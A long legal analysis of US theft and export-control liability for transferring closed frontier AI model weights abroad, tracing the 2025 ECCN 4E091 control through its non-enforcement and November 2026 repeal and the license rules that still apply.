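# Criminal export-control liability for moving frontier AI model weights abroad

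## Model weights, export control and theft law: the basic terms

US federal prosecutors can charge the transfer of an advanced AI model's weights to another country as theft from the company that built the model, or as an export without a government license. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The theft charges come from statutes on trade secrets, economic espionage and computer hacking, and the export charge comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

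In January 2025, a Commerce Department rule added the weights of certain unpublished models to the department's export-control list, under entry ECCN 4E091. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed the entry and rescinded most of the old rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To bring an export charge over a transfer made today, a prosecutor therefore has to find a license requirement elsewhere in the regulations. Even if there is one, the charge may not deter anyone whom theft law does not already deter.

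### What weights are and why a copy is valuable

A large language model is a long series of arithmetic calculations. Its developer chooses the architecture, which is the layout of the calculations, and then trains the model. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the weights, which are numbers used in the calculations, to make its predictions slightly better. The weights stay fixed after training, and running the model means passing new input through the same calculations. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein described weights as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model.

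Producing a model's weights takes far more computation and time than copying them. Training that requires 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would take about 9,500 years on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of the data-center chips that Nvidia began selling in 2022. Thirty thousand such chips would need 116 days at full speed, and longer in practice because real chips do not run at full speed. If the finished model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the file is two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send it anywhere in about four and a half hours.

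Stealing a model's weights also spares the thief the expense of data and algorithms. RAND, an American research organization, pointed out in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights embody a developer's spending on these as well as on computing, so an attacker who gets them has "direct access to the crown jewels". This applies most strongly to frontier models, which RAND defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development.

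Model weights are easier to steal whole than the know-how behind them. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasted weights, which a company can isolate as a discrete digital object, with the techniques used to produce them, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and the heads of staff. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but a thief who copies them once has the complete product. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations that went into them.

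A copy of a model's weights has limited value on its own, because its holder still needs the architecture, the chips to run the model and people who can operate it. The copy also loses value over time. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reported that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, a rival could match the model two years later with an eighth of the original computing, without stealing anything. Stealing weights therefore mainly saves time, which matters most to someone who cannot get the chips for a training run.

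Money is a secondary concern for governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs civilian export control, gave its reasons in the preamble to the January 2025 rule (FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). BIS relied on a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, support powerful offensive cyber operations, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and assist mass surveillance. These were forecasts about what improving models would make possible, and BIS also expected large benefits in fields such as healthcare and education. The risks explain why a state might want to stop a transfer that the developer doesn't object to. Once a copy runs on somebody else's machines, the developer can no longer monitor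 how people use it, suspend an account or withdraw the model.

### Closed weights, published weights and exfiltration

A closed-weight model is one whose weights have not been published. The public may still be able to use it, usually through an application programming interface (API), which sends users' questions to the model and returns its answers. Rozenshtein noted that the weights never leave the developer's servers. Anyone can download the weights of a published model and run it.

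Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations, export law treats software or technology as published when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One listed way to do this is to post it on a website open to the public. Published material falls outside the export regulations and can be sent abroad without a license, with narrow exceptions for encryption software and certain files used to make firearms. Publication by the owner also removes most of the basis for a theft charge, because a trade secret has to be secret. This section therefore concerns closed weights, apart from the difficult case of a file that somebody publishes without the owner's consent.

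Exfiltration means copying weights out of the developer's systems without permission. An employee can do it with a valid password, and an outsider can do it by breaking in. The weights can leave in one large upload or leak out slowly. The January 2025 rule came with security guidelines for data centers that wanted a special trusted status, and the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and regulations, shows that BIS meant them to cover slow leaks (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). A data center had to monitor and cap the rate at which information left through every interface that could reach the weights. If the normal rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the data center could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For the two-terabyte file above, that rate is about 127 kilobytes a second, less than an ordinary video stream.

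### How export control works

Under export control, a government lists goods and knowledge that it does not want to reach certain places or people, and requires anyone who wants to send them there to get permission first. The United States runs several such systems. For example, the State Department controls weapons and other defense articles, and the Treasury Department administers sanctions. The Commerce Department handles most civilian goods and most "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

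ECRA authorizes the President to regulate exports and directs him to do so primarily through Commerce, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Commerce may keep a control list, require licenses and investigate violations. BIS does this work through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules under the act. A license is BIS's permission for a transaction. Willfully exporting without a required license is a crime under ECRA. "Willfully" broadly means knowing that the conduct is unlawful.

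The EAR cover a very wide range of items, but most of what they cover needs no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the rules, covers all items in the United States, all US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain American content or derive from American technology. "Items" here means physical goods, software and technology. Published material and items that another agency exclusively controls are excluded. Everything else is "subject to the EAR", which means that it falls within BIS's jurisdiction. A license requirement has to come from some other provision. According to BIS guidance, "a relatively small percentage" of exports need a license application.

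License requirements usually come from the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 4E091, the 4 stands for the category of computers, the E for technology (as opposed to hardware or software), and the last three digits for the particular entry. The entry also gives the government's reasons for controlling the item, such as national security or regional stability. An exporter then looks up the destination in the Commerce Country Chart. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the list and chart together show whether a listed item needs a license for a given country.

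Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry on the list are labeled EAR99. They range from household goods to quite sophisticated products that nobody has thought to list or that BIS has decided not to list. EAR99 items need no license in most situations, according to a BIS Q&A reposted by the marine insurer Steamship Mutual. They can still need one if they are going to an embargoed country, to an "end-user of concern" or into a prohibited use.

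Since the repeal of ECCN 4E091, closed weights have had no entry of their own, so a closed model's weights are EAR99 unless another entry describes them. China is under a US arms embargo but not a general trade embargo, so an EAR99 file can ordinarily go there without a license. A license may still be required, depending on who receives the file and what the recipient intends to do with it. BIS can also impose a license requirement on an individual company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a notice that a specified transaction now needs a license.

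### Whose permission counts

Theft law protects the owner of the weights against takings the owner did not permit. If the developer agrees to hand over a copy, there is no theft, even if the transfer is bad for the country. Export law protects the state's interest in where the weights go, and it also binds their owner. A developer that built a model with its own money and holds every right in it still needs a license wherever the EAR require one.

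A June 2026 case that involved no theft illustrates the second point. Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic a letter that, by Anthropic's account, ordered it to suspend access to its two newest models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the legal basis plausible, though Commerce had not published it, but doubted that using a model remotely is an "export." He considered the weights themselves the clearest fit for export law, because they are the actual technology.

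The two permissions are independent. An engineer who gives weights to a competitor in Texas run entirely by Americans may be guilty of theft, but the file has not gone to a foreign country or a foreign person. A developer that sends its own weights abroad without a required license may have violated the EAR without wronging any owner. An employee who steals weights and sends them overseas may face both kinds of charge for the same act. A trade-secret charge requires proof that the information was secret and that its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. An export charge instead requires proof that a license requirement applied on the day of the transfer and that the defendant acted willfully.

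### Four situations

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a US developer copies the weights of an unpublished model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and uploads them to a startup's server in Shenzhen. The engineer was allowed to work with the file but not to take it, and BIS issued no license. This is exfiltration by an insider. If the engineer intended or knew that the upload would benefit the Chinese government, the theft may be economic espionage, a more serious offense than ordinary trade-secret theft. If the startup is on one of BIS's lists of restricted parties, even an EAR99 file may need a license. The engineer's knowledge of export rules also matters, because a criminal export-control violation must be willful.

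In one variant, a hacker abroad breaks into the developer's servers over the internet and takes the weights without ever entering the United States. The developer has lost the same file, and it has left the country, but nobody inside the country chose to send it. It is less obvious here who the exporter is, and American police may never be able to arrest the hacker.

In another scenario, a foreign company buys the stolen copy but had no part in the break-in and sent nothing out of the United States. The EAR cover US-origin items wherever they are, so the weights remain under BIS's jurisdiction even after they cross a border or change hands. Sending them from one foreign country to another is a reexport under the regulations and can require its own license. The company's liability would depend heavily on what it knew about where the file came from.

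In the last variant, the developer itself sends the weights to a foreign data center without a license, perhaps to serve customers there more quickly. Theft law does not apply because the developer owns the file and consents to the transfer. If the EAR required a license for that data center, the developer may have committed an export offense. Otherwise, the transfer is lawful under both export-control and theft law.

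What would an export charge add in each of the four situations?

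## The 2025 control on closed model weights, from adoption to repeal

On paper, ECCN 4E091 made that question easy for prosecutors. Between May 2025 and November 2026, it required a license for the engineer's upload to Shenzhen, for a foreign buyer's transfer of the stolen copy to another country, and for many of the developer's own transfers.

The entry came from the January 2025 "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the Diffusion Rule, which BIS published five days before the Biden administration ended. Commerce never enforced it. Its terms still matter because anyone drafting a new control on weights would probably start from them, and because some people who moved weights before the repeal may still be liable.

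### Which weights the entry covered

The entry controlled the weights (which it called "parameters") of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. According to the official text on FR Tracker, exporters had to count every mathematical operation in the main training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), but not the work of collecting and cleaning the data.

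BIS explained how to count training operations using a simple model with N weights in one densely connected layer. Passing one piece of training data forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a language model with a trillion weights reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion word fragments. The engineer's hypothetical model, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, would have needed about 50 trillion.

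BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train it as well. Suppose a lab trained a compact model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, mostly on answers from a closed model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Under the entry, the compact model would have counted as using more than 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its weights would have needed a license.

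Published weights were outside the entry, as they are outside the export regulations in general. Models derived from published weights were also outside it if the additional training did not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of another figure that changed over time, whichever was higher.

The moving figure was the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model of the day on a set of widely used benchmarks. The control did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than this, even if it had passed 10²⁶. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a stronger one was available to everyone. If there was guidance from BIS, or technical opinions from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, an exporter could use it to classify its own model. Otherwise it could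 ask BIS for a ruling.

### Where the weights could go

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the regulations required a license to send these weights to any country, including close allies, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The text in AGORA lists 18 favored destinations besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS planned to apply a presumption of denial to license applications if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters anywhere else. India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland were not on the list. Because the test depended on headquarters, the London office of a Singaporean bank would have faced the same presumption as the bank's head office.

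Companies from the favored destinations often would not have needed to apply for a license. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization would have let them receive controlled weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. An American developer could therefore have sent weights to its own data center in Brazil, but would have needed a license to give them to a Brazilian company.

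The exception came with conditions on how the recipient stored the weights. The data center had to meet a demanding federal security standard for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The core server areas could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, or the operator could install an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The weights had to sit on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data, and the limits on outgoing data described earlier also applied. Anyone who had worked for the government, the military or an intelligence service of China or another arms-embargoed country could not enter the data center unescorted, and former employees of companies based in those countries needed additional checks. Operators had until January 15, 2026 to comply with these security provisions, eight months longer than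 with the rest of the rule.

The storage conditions probably mattered more for preventing theft than the license requirement did. A thief would ignore the license requirement, but companies had a reason to guard the weights properly if they wanted to keep using an exception.

### Foreign-made weights, employees and cloud providers

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because its maker used American technology or equipment. Under the new section 734.9(l), weights produced abroad were subject to the EAR if they met the definition in 4E091 and came from a facility whose major components included advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. BIS had found that many foreign developers of advanced models were using such chips.

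A company in Mumbai that trained a large enough model on American chips would thus have needed a U.S. license to give the weights to another company in Mumbai. Fine-tuning the model on other hardware or compressing the weights would not have removed this requirement. If a hacker stole qualifying weights from a developer in Seoul and another person sent them on to China, that second transfer could have violated American export law even though neither the developer nor the file was American. The provision did not cover models trained entirely on chips outside the EAR.

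The EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Without an exemption, a lab in San Francisco might have needed a license before letting an Indian or Chinese engineer work with its weights. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favored destinations, but not contractors or visiting researchers as such. The exemption applied only to deemed exports, so it did not protect an employee who sent the weights to another country. The engineer in the first hypothetical case could lawfully have had access to the weights whatever his nationality, and the violation would have begun with the upload.

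A cloud provider that trains a model for a customer normally hands over the finished weights. If the customer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company, the handover may be purely domestic, but the subsidiary can then send the weights to its parent. BIS added this situation to its "red flags", the circumstances that should make an exporter ask more questions. A provider helping to train a 4E091 model for a company from outside the favored destinations was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. Otherwise, BIS warned, the provider might have "aided and abetted" a violation. A criminal charge would have depended on what the provider knew and intended, but the published red flag would at least have made it harder for a provider to claim ignorance.

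### BIS's reasons and the case against them

In the preamble on FR Tracker, BIS argued that a hostile government could obtain or reverse-engineer an advanced model's architecture, but that the model would produce nothing meaningful without its trained weights. Training new weights would require thousands of advanced chips, and the United States had been restricting sales of those chips to China since October 2022. Anyone who obtained finished weights could skip the training, so a control on weights would close a gap in the control on chips.

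The other argument concerned diversion, in which an item ends up with someone the government did not approve. Chips can also be diverted, but weights can be copied with ordinary computers, and BIS thought a single leak would be difficult to contain. It gave the example of a terrorist organization, which would gain permanent access to all of a model's capabilities if it obtained the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

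To identify dangerous models, BIS used the number of training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research showing that, for a given architecture, performance improves with more computing. It saw no use in controlling models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable models. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because government experts expected the next generation of models, trained at that level, to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. BIS acknowledged that better measures might become available.

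The argument about chips is a persuasive account of why weights are valuable to a country that cannot buy enough hardware, but it does not follow that a license requirement would keep the weights away from that country. The developers most likely to obey the requirement also had the strongest commercial reasons to keep their weights secret, and BIS assessed that they already held them closely. The rule could still improve security at foreign sites and give prosecutors a charge to bring after a theft.

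Publication was a larger gap. A developer needed a license to give its weights to one customer in Dubai, but could publish them for anyone to download, including the Chinese military, without one. The rule's data-center guidelines stated that nothing in them prevented intentional publication. BIS defended this choice on the grounds that open models help small research groups, safety researchers and specialized businesses such as translation services. It also assessed that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It accepted that both judgments could change and promised to keep monitoring the risks. Commercial interest would have kept some weights closed, because a developer that publishes its model gives up exclusive use of it, but a company can change its business strategy at any time.

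In an announcement that GAO quoted, the incoming administration rejected the whole rule as "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Commerce later told GAO that dropping enforcement would have a significant positive effect on the market. This argument was mainly about cost, and it is strongest for companies outside the 18 favored destinations, because they would have faced a presumption of denial even with a legitimate use and good security.

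### How the threshold aged

By the end of 2026, 10²⁶ operations was a poor dividing line between dangerous and harmless models because training methods had continued to improve. If the computing needed kept halving every eight months, the pace described earlier, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ in December 2026, or about a seventh of the threshold.

Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" on December 4, 2026. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported on the paper in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art. On a straightforward count, a thief in 2026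 could have taken the weights of a leading American model that 4E091 did not cover.

Kaplan's paper was about a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest phase of training, but its data show how much capability can change for other reasons. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower score (137 against 149). Kaplan attributed such gaps to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked.

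The rule counted operations spent on reinforcement learning, and it may have counted more of them than developers usually do. A model in this phase learns largely from its own attempts. BIS treated different versions of one model as a single data-generating model, so an exporter would arguably have had to add the computing that produced those attempts once the attempts accounted for more than ten percent of training. For a model that learned from a larger closed model, the exporter would also have had to count the larger model's training. Some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ operations could therefore have exceeded that threshold under the rule's accounting, with the number depending on what data they learned from.

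These complications would have affected prosecutions. Inspectors can examine a chip to see whether it meets a performance limit, but a file of weights shows only how many weights there are, not how much data the developer used, and the calculation needs both. Prosecutors would have needed the developer's training records. In a theft case, the developer is the victim and would presumably provide them, though it might not want its training methods discussed at trial. In a case against the developer, the defendant would hold the records.

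Better open models would have narrowed the control further. A closed model needed a license only if it reached both 10²⁶ operations and the moving figure set by the best published model. In January 2025, BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the fixed threshold determined which closed models needed a license. If someone had later published a model whose performance would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the engineer's model, at 3 × 10²⁶, would have dropped out of the entry. Uploading it to Shenzhen would no longer have required a license under 4E091. The allowance for modifying open models would also have grown, from 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶.

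In many cases this would have been a sensible result, since a thief gains little from a model that is no better than a free one. But the entry's test was based on operations, while BIS's explanation in the preamble was based on capabilities, and a model trained with more operations is not always more capable. BIS noted that closed developers had proprietary methods that got more capability out of the same computing. With such methods, a developer might use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to build a model that was clearly better than the best open one. If matching the open model by published methods took 4 × 10²⁶, the better model would have been exempt. Conversely, if an open model needed only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to equal an inefficient closed model that had used 2 × 10²⁶, the closed model would have stayed under control even though an equally good one was available for download.

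BIS had also specified that the moving threshold should not fall as algorithms improved, so that exporters would have certainty. Models could therefore drop out of the entry as better algorithms let developers use less computing, and better open models could remove more, but only an amendment by BIS could have lowered the threshold in response. Without one, keeping 4E091 in force would have helped a prosecutor in 2026 less than its broad wording suggests, because the entry might not have covered many of the models most worth stealing.

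### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before its publication, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13, Commerce said in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and planned to replace it. GAO noticed that the web version of the release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version, dated a day earlier, said it had "initiated" one. A reader of the web version could easily have concluded that the rule had already been rescinded.

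The control on weights remained in the regulations because an agency has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one, and Commerce took eighteen months to do so. In an early attempt, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier government agenda had described the plan as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, without making clear whether the control on weights was among them.

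Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether Commerce's non-enforcement announcement was a rule that it should have sent to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce replied that it had only explained how it would use its enforcement discretion, and that the rulemaking to repeal the Diffusion Rule was still under way. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, but found in decision B-337935, issued on May 12, 2026, that the non-enforcement policy was a rule. It reasoned that Commerce had suspended a whole set of obligations for everyone instead of setting priorities among cases.

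For anyone who had exported weights, GAO's more important statement was that the Diffusion Rule remained "legally in effect" until Commerce completed the repeal. GAO also found that Commerce was acting as if it had already repealed the rule, so the rights and obligations in it no longer functioned in practice. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

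GAO's decision did not make Commerce enforce the rule. In June 2026, when Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, 4E091 was still in the regulations and the announced policy was still not to enforce it. In mid-November, BIS released a broader rule on chips and remote computing. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), did not mention model weights. But Morrison Foerster reported that the rule removed 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, while keeping both a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an older jurisdictional rule on foreign-made advanced chips. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so it could still revise the rule.

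### Liability for transfers made before the repeal

A company that sent covered weights abroad in March 2025, for example, faces no liability under 4E091. The entry was in effect, but BIS had expressly told exporters that they did not have to comply with it before May 15. Liability is harder to assess for exports from May 15, 2025 through November 18, 2026, when the regulations required a license but Commerce had announced that it would not enforce the requirement.

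Repealing the regulation did not cancel liability for earlier violations. Under an old common-law rule, the repeal of a criminal statute ends prosecutions for past violations unless the legislature provides otherwise. Congress has largely reversed this rule for federal statutes, but its general saving provision refers only to the repeal of statutes. The Supreme Court addressed the repeal of regulations in *United States v. Hark* (1944). The government had revoked a wartime regulation capping beef prices before prosecutors indicted sellers for exceeding the cap. The Court allowed the prosecution because the statute that made it a crime to violate price regulations was still in force, and the sellers had allegedly broken the regulation while it applied to them.

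The same reasoning fits 4E091 well. ECRA is still in force and punishes willful violations of the regulations issued under it. BIS removed one entry from the control list but did not change the criminal provision. Prosecuting someone for a transfer made before the repeal would not be retroactive punishment, because the license requirement existed on the day of the transfer.

A defendant could try to distinguish *Hark*, where the Court relied partly on the fact that the price-control statute expressed a continuing policy. Commerce rejected the entire Diffusion Rule as bad policy before anyone had to comply, rather than simply updating the control on weights, so a defendant could argue that no policy was left to enforce. This argument would probably fail, because the policy that mattered in *Hark* was the statute's, and Congress has not changed ECRA's purpose of controlling exports for national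 security. It could still persuade a prosecutor not to bring the case.

Reliance on the May 2025 announcement is a more promising defense. Federal courts sometimes acquit or dismiss when a responsible official has told the defendant that the conduct was legal and the defendant reasonably believed it, a defense called entrapment by estoppel. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government charged a company with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Supreme Court held that the company should have been allowed to show that the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had misled it into thinking it did not need one. The Corps administered those permits much as BIS administers licenses under the EAR, so BIS's statements about license requirements can support the same defense.

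A promise not to enforce a rule is different from a statement that the conduct is legal. A federal court in California relied on this distinction in *United States v. Stacy* (2010) when it refused to dismiss drug charges. The defendant had pointed to official statements that the Justice Department would not prioritize prosecuting medical-marijuana users and suppliers who followed state law. Commerce's announcement likewise set out how its own staff would act, and it was not a promise by the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring criminal charges.

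Even so, the announcement went further than the marijuana statements did. It covered everyone subject to the rule, without exceptions for serious cases. It described the rule's requirements in the past tense, and the web version suggested that the rescission had already happened. The prosecution could cite GAO's finding that the rule remained in effect, and the defense could cite GAO's finding that its obligations no longer functioned. Commerce's failure to send the announcement to Congress would probably matter less, because this defense depends on what the responsible agency told the public, and exporters had no reason to check whether Commerce had sent it.

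How reasonable a company's reliance was depends on when it made the transfer. In the summer of 2025, it could point to an unqualified public statement by the agency in charge. After May 12, 2026, Commerce had not withdrawn its promise, but GAO had published its view that the rule was still law.

The announcement did not free chip exporters from an older license requirement. That requirement, dating from November 2023, covered advanced chips for foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the provision to mention only a lower tier of processors, because a new worldwide requirement would cover the more powerful ones. Once Commerce stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, the rewritten text appeared to leave the more powerful chips out. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 that the original requirement still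 applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The defense has an easier case with weights, because the Diffusion Rule created the control on them and there was no older list entry to revive. Other parts of the EAR, such as restrictions on particular recipients, still applied to weights.

This defense would be easier for a developer that read the announcement, took legal advice and sent weights to its own data center, because it can show actual reliance. A thief would have more trouble. An engineer who secretly uploaded the file to Shenzhen and had never heard of the Diffusion Rule could not show that he relied on the announcement, though his ignorance might still help him because prosecutors would have to prove that he acted willfully.

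ECRA sets no limitation period for crimes, so the general federal period of five years applies. In 2024 Congress extended the period for violations of the main sanctions statute to ten years, but that change did not cover ECRA. Prosecutors would ordinarily have until May 2030 to obtain an indictment for a transfer on May 15, 2025, and until November 2031 for a transfer on November 18, 2026. The period stops running while a defendant is a fugitive from justice. A court can also suspend it for up to three years while the government waits for evidence from a foreign country, which could easily be necessary in a case about weights on a foreign server.

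These dates extend well past January 2029, when a new presidential term begins. The next administration could decide that the non-enforcement policy was a mistake, and *Hark* would not stop it from charging an old violation. The case would be hard to win against a developer that had openly relied on the announcement, but more realistic against a thief if the training records put the model clearly above the threshold. A prosecutor with good evidence of theft would already have the theft charges, though, and would have to decide whether the additional count was worth a trial about training operations, open-model benchmarks and a rule that the agency that issued it had disowned.

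## Export rules that can still reach unlisted weights

Prosecutors cannot use 4E091 for a transfer made on or after November 19, 2026. The repeal of 4E091 also removed its foreign direct product rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so weights trained abroad no longer fall under the EAR solely because they were trained on American chips. BIS still has jurisdiction over weights produced in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) pointed out that the underlying authority in ECRA and the EAR survived the repeal. But a license requirement now has to come from another list entry, the identity or plans of the recipient, or a notice that BIS sends to a particular company.

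### How closed weights are classified now

The weights of an ordinary commercial model are probably EAR99, because no other entry clearly describes them. An exporter who wants certainty can ask BIS for a ruling.

An exporter would have to check both the software and technology entries, because BIS called AI models software programs in the preamble to the January 2025 rule but placed their weights in a technology entry.

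The entries on hacking tools come closest to describing a frontier model. Since 2022 the list has covered software "specially designed" or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, which is code that gets past a computer's defenses to take data or change how a program runs. A related entry covers technology for developing intrusion software. Some frontier models can find unknown security flaws and write programs that exploit them, but that ability alone does not make a general-purpose model "specially designed" for hacking.

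The technology entry is harder to rule out. Rozenshtein noted that the EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use an item, and that this arguably covers some of a model's output. The weights themselves are less clearly such information, because nobody can read an exploit from a file of numbers without running the model. Commerce relied on neither entry when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, although hacking was the reported concern.

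A specialized model could be classified differently. If a developer fine-tuned a version specifically to write exploits, the hacking entries would fit it much better. If a defense contractor trained a model on controlled weapons designs and the model could reproduce them, the weights might fall under the State Department's rules on weapons data. The engineer's model in the hypothetical is neither, so the rest of this section treats it as EAR99.

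### Which destinations, recipients and uses require a license

The simplest rules for EAR99 items apply to whole countries. Almost everything subject to the EAR needs a license for export to Cuba or North Korea, apart from some food and medicine, and Treasury's sanctions impose similar restrictions on Iran. An engineer who uploaded weights to a server in Pyongyang without a license would violate these rules whoever ran the server, but the rules do not cover uploads to China.

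For China, the most important rule is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Each listing specifies which items need a license, and many cover everything subject to the EAR. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, has had a listing that broad since 2019. If the engineer sent the stolen weights to Huawei without a license, he violated the EAR, but he probably did not if he sent them to an unlisted startup in the same city and knew of no military or weapons use.

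The startup's owners may also matter, depending on the date. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explained that a listing historically did not extend to a legally separate subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. The rule adds stakes together, so a startup would be covered if one listed company owned 30 percent and another owned 20 percent. Control without ownership, such as through board seats, is not enough.

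BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports. The latest extension keeps the rule suspended through January 10, 2027, in line with the truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Depending on negotiations over rare earths, an upload to a wholly owned but unlisted subsidiary of a listed company could therefore be lawful under the EAR in December 2026 and unlawful a few weeks later.

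Under section 744.21 alone, the engineer would need a license to send the weights to the Russian military but not to the Chinese military. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it is going to the Russian or Belarusian military. For the Chinese military, the automatic requirement covers only the items in a supplement to the regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* reproduces as of August 2026. The list's computer section covers certain computers, real-time operating systems, tools for checking programs and some related software, but the list includes neither model weights nor EAR99 items in general.

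The exception is section 744.22, which covers any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, if the exporter knows that it is intended for a military-intelligence organization of China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as one example, and the definition includes any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. If the engineer knew that the startup would pass the weights to that bureau, he needed a license even though the startup itself was on no list.

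Section 744.22 does not cover China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, because the ministry is not part of the armed forces. For such agencies, it refers exporters back to 744.21, which for China covers only the items listed in the supplement, and weights are not listed. An engineer could apparently deliver EAR99 weights to the ministry, knowing who was receiving them, without violating either section, unless the office or front company involved is on the Entity List. This is a serious gap in the use of export law against espionage. The economic espionage statute has no such gap because it covers theft intended to benefit any part of a foreign government.

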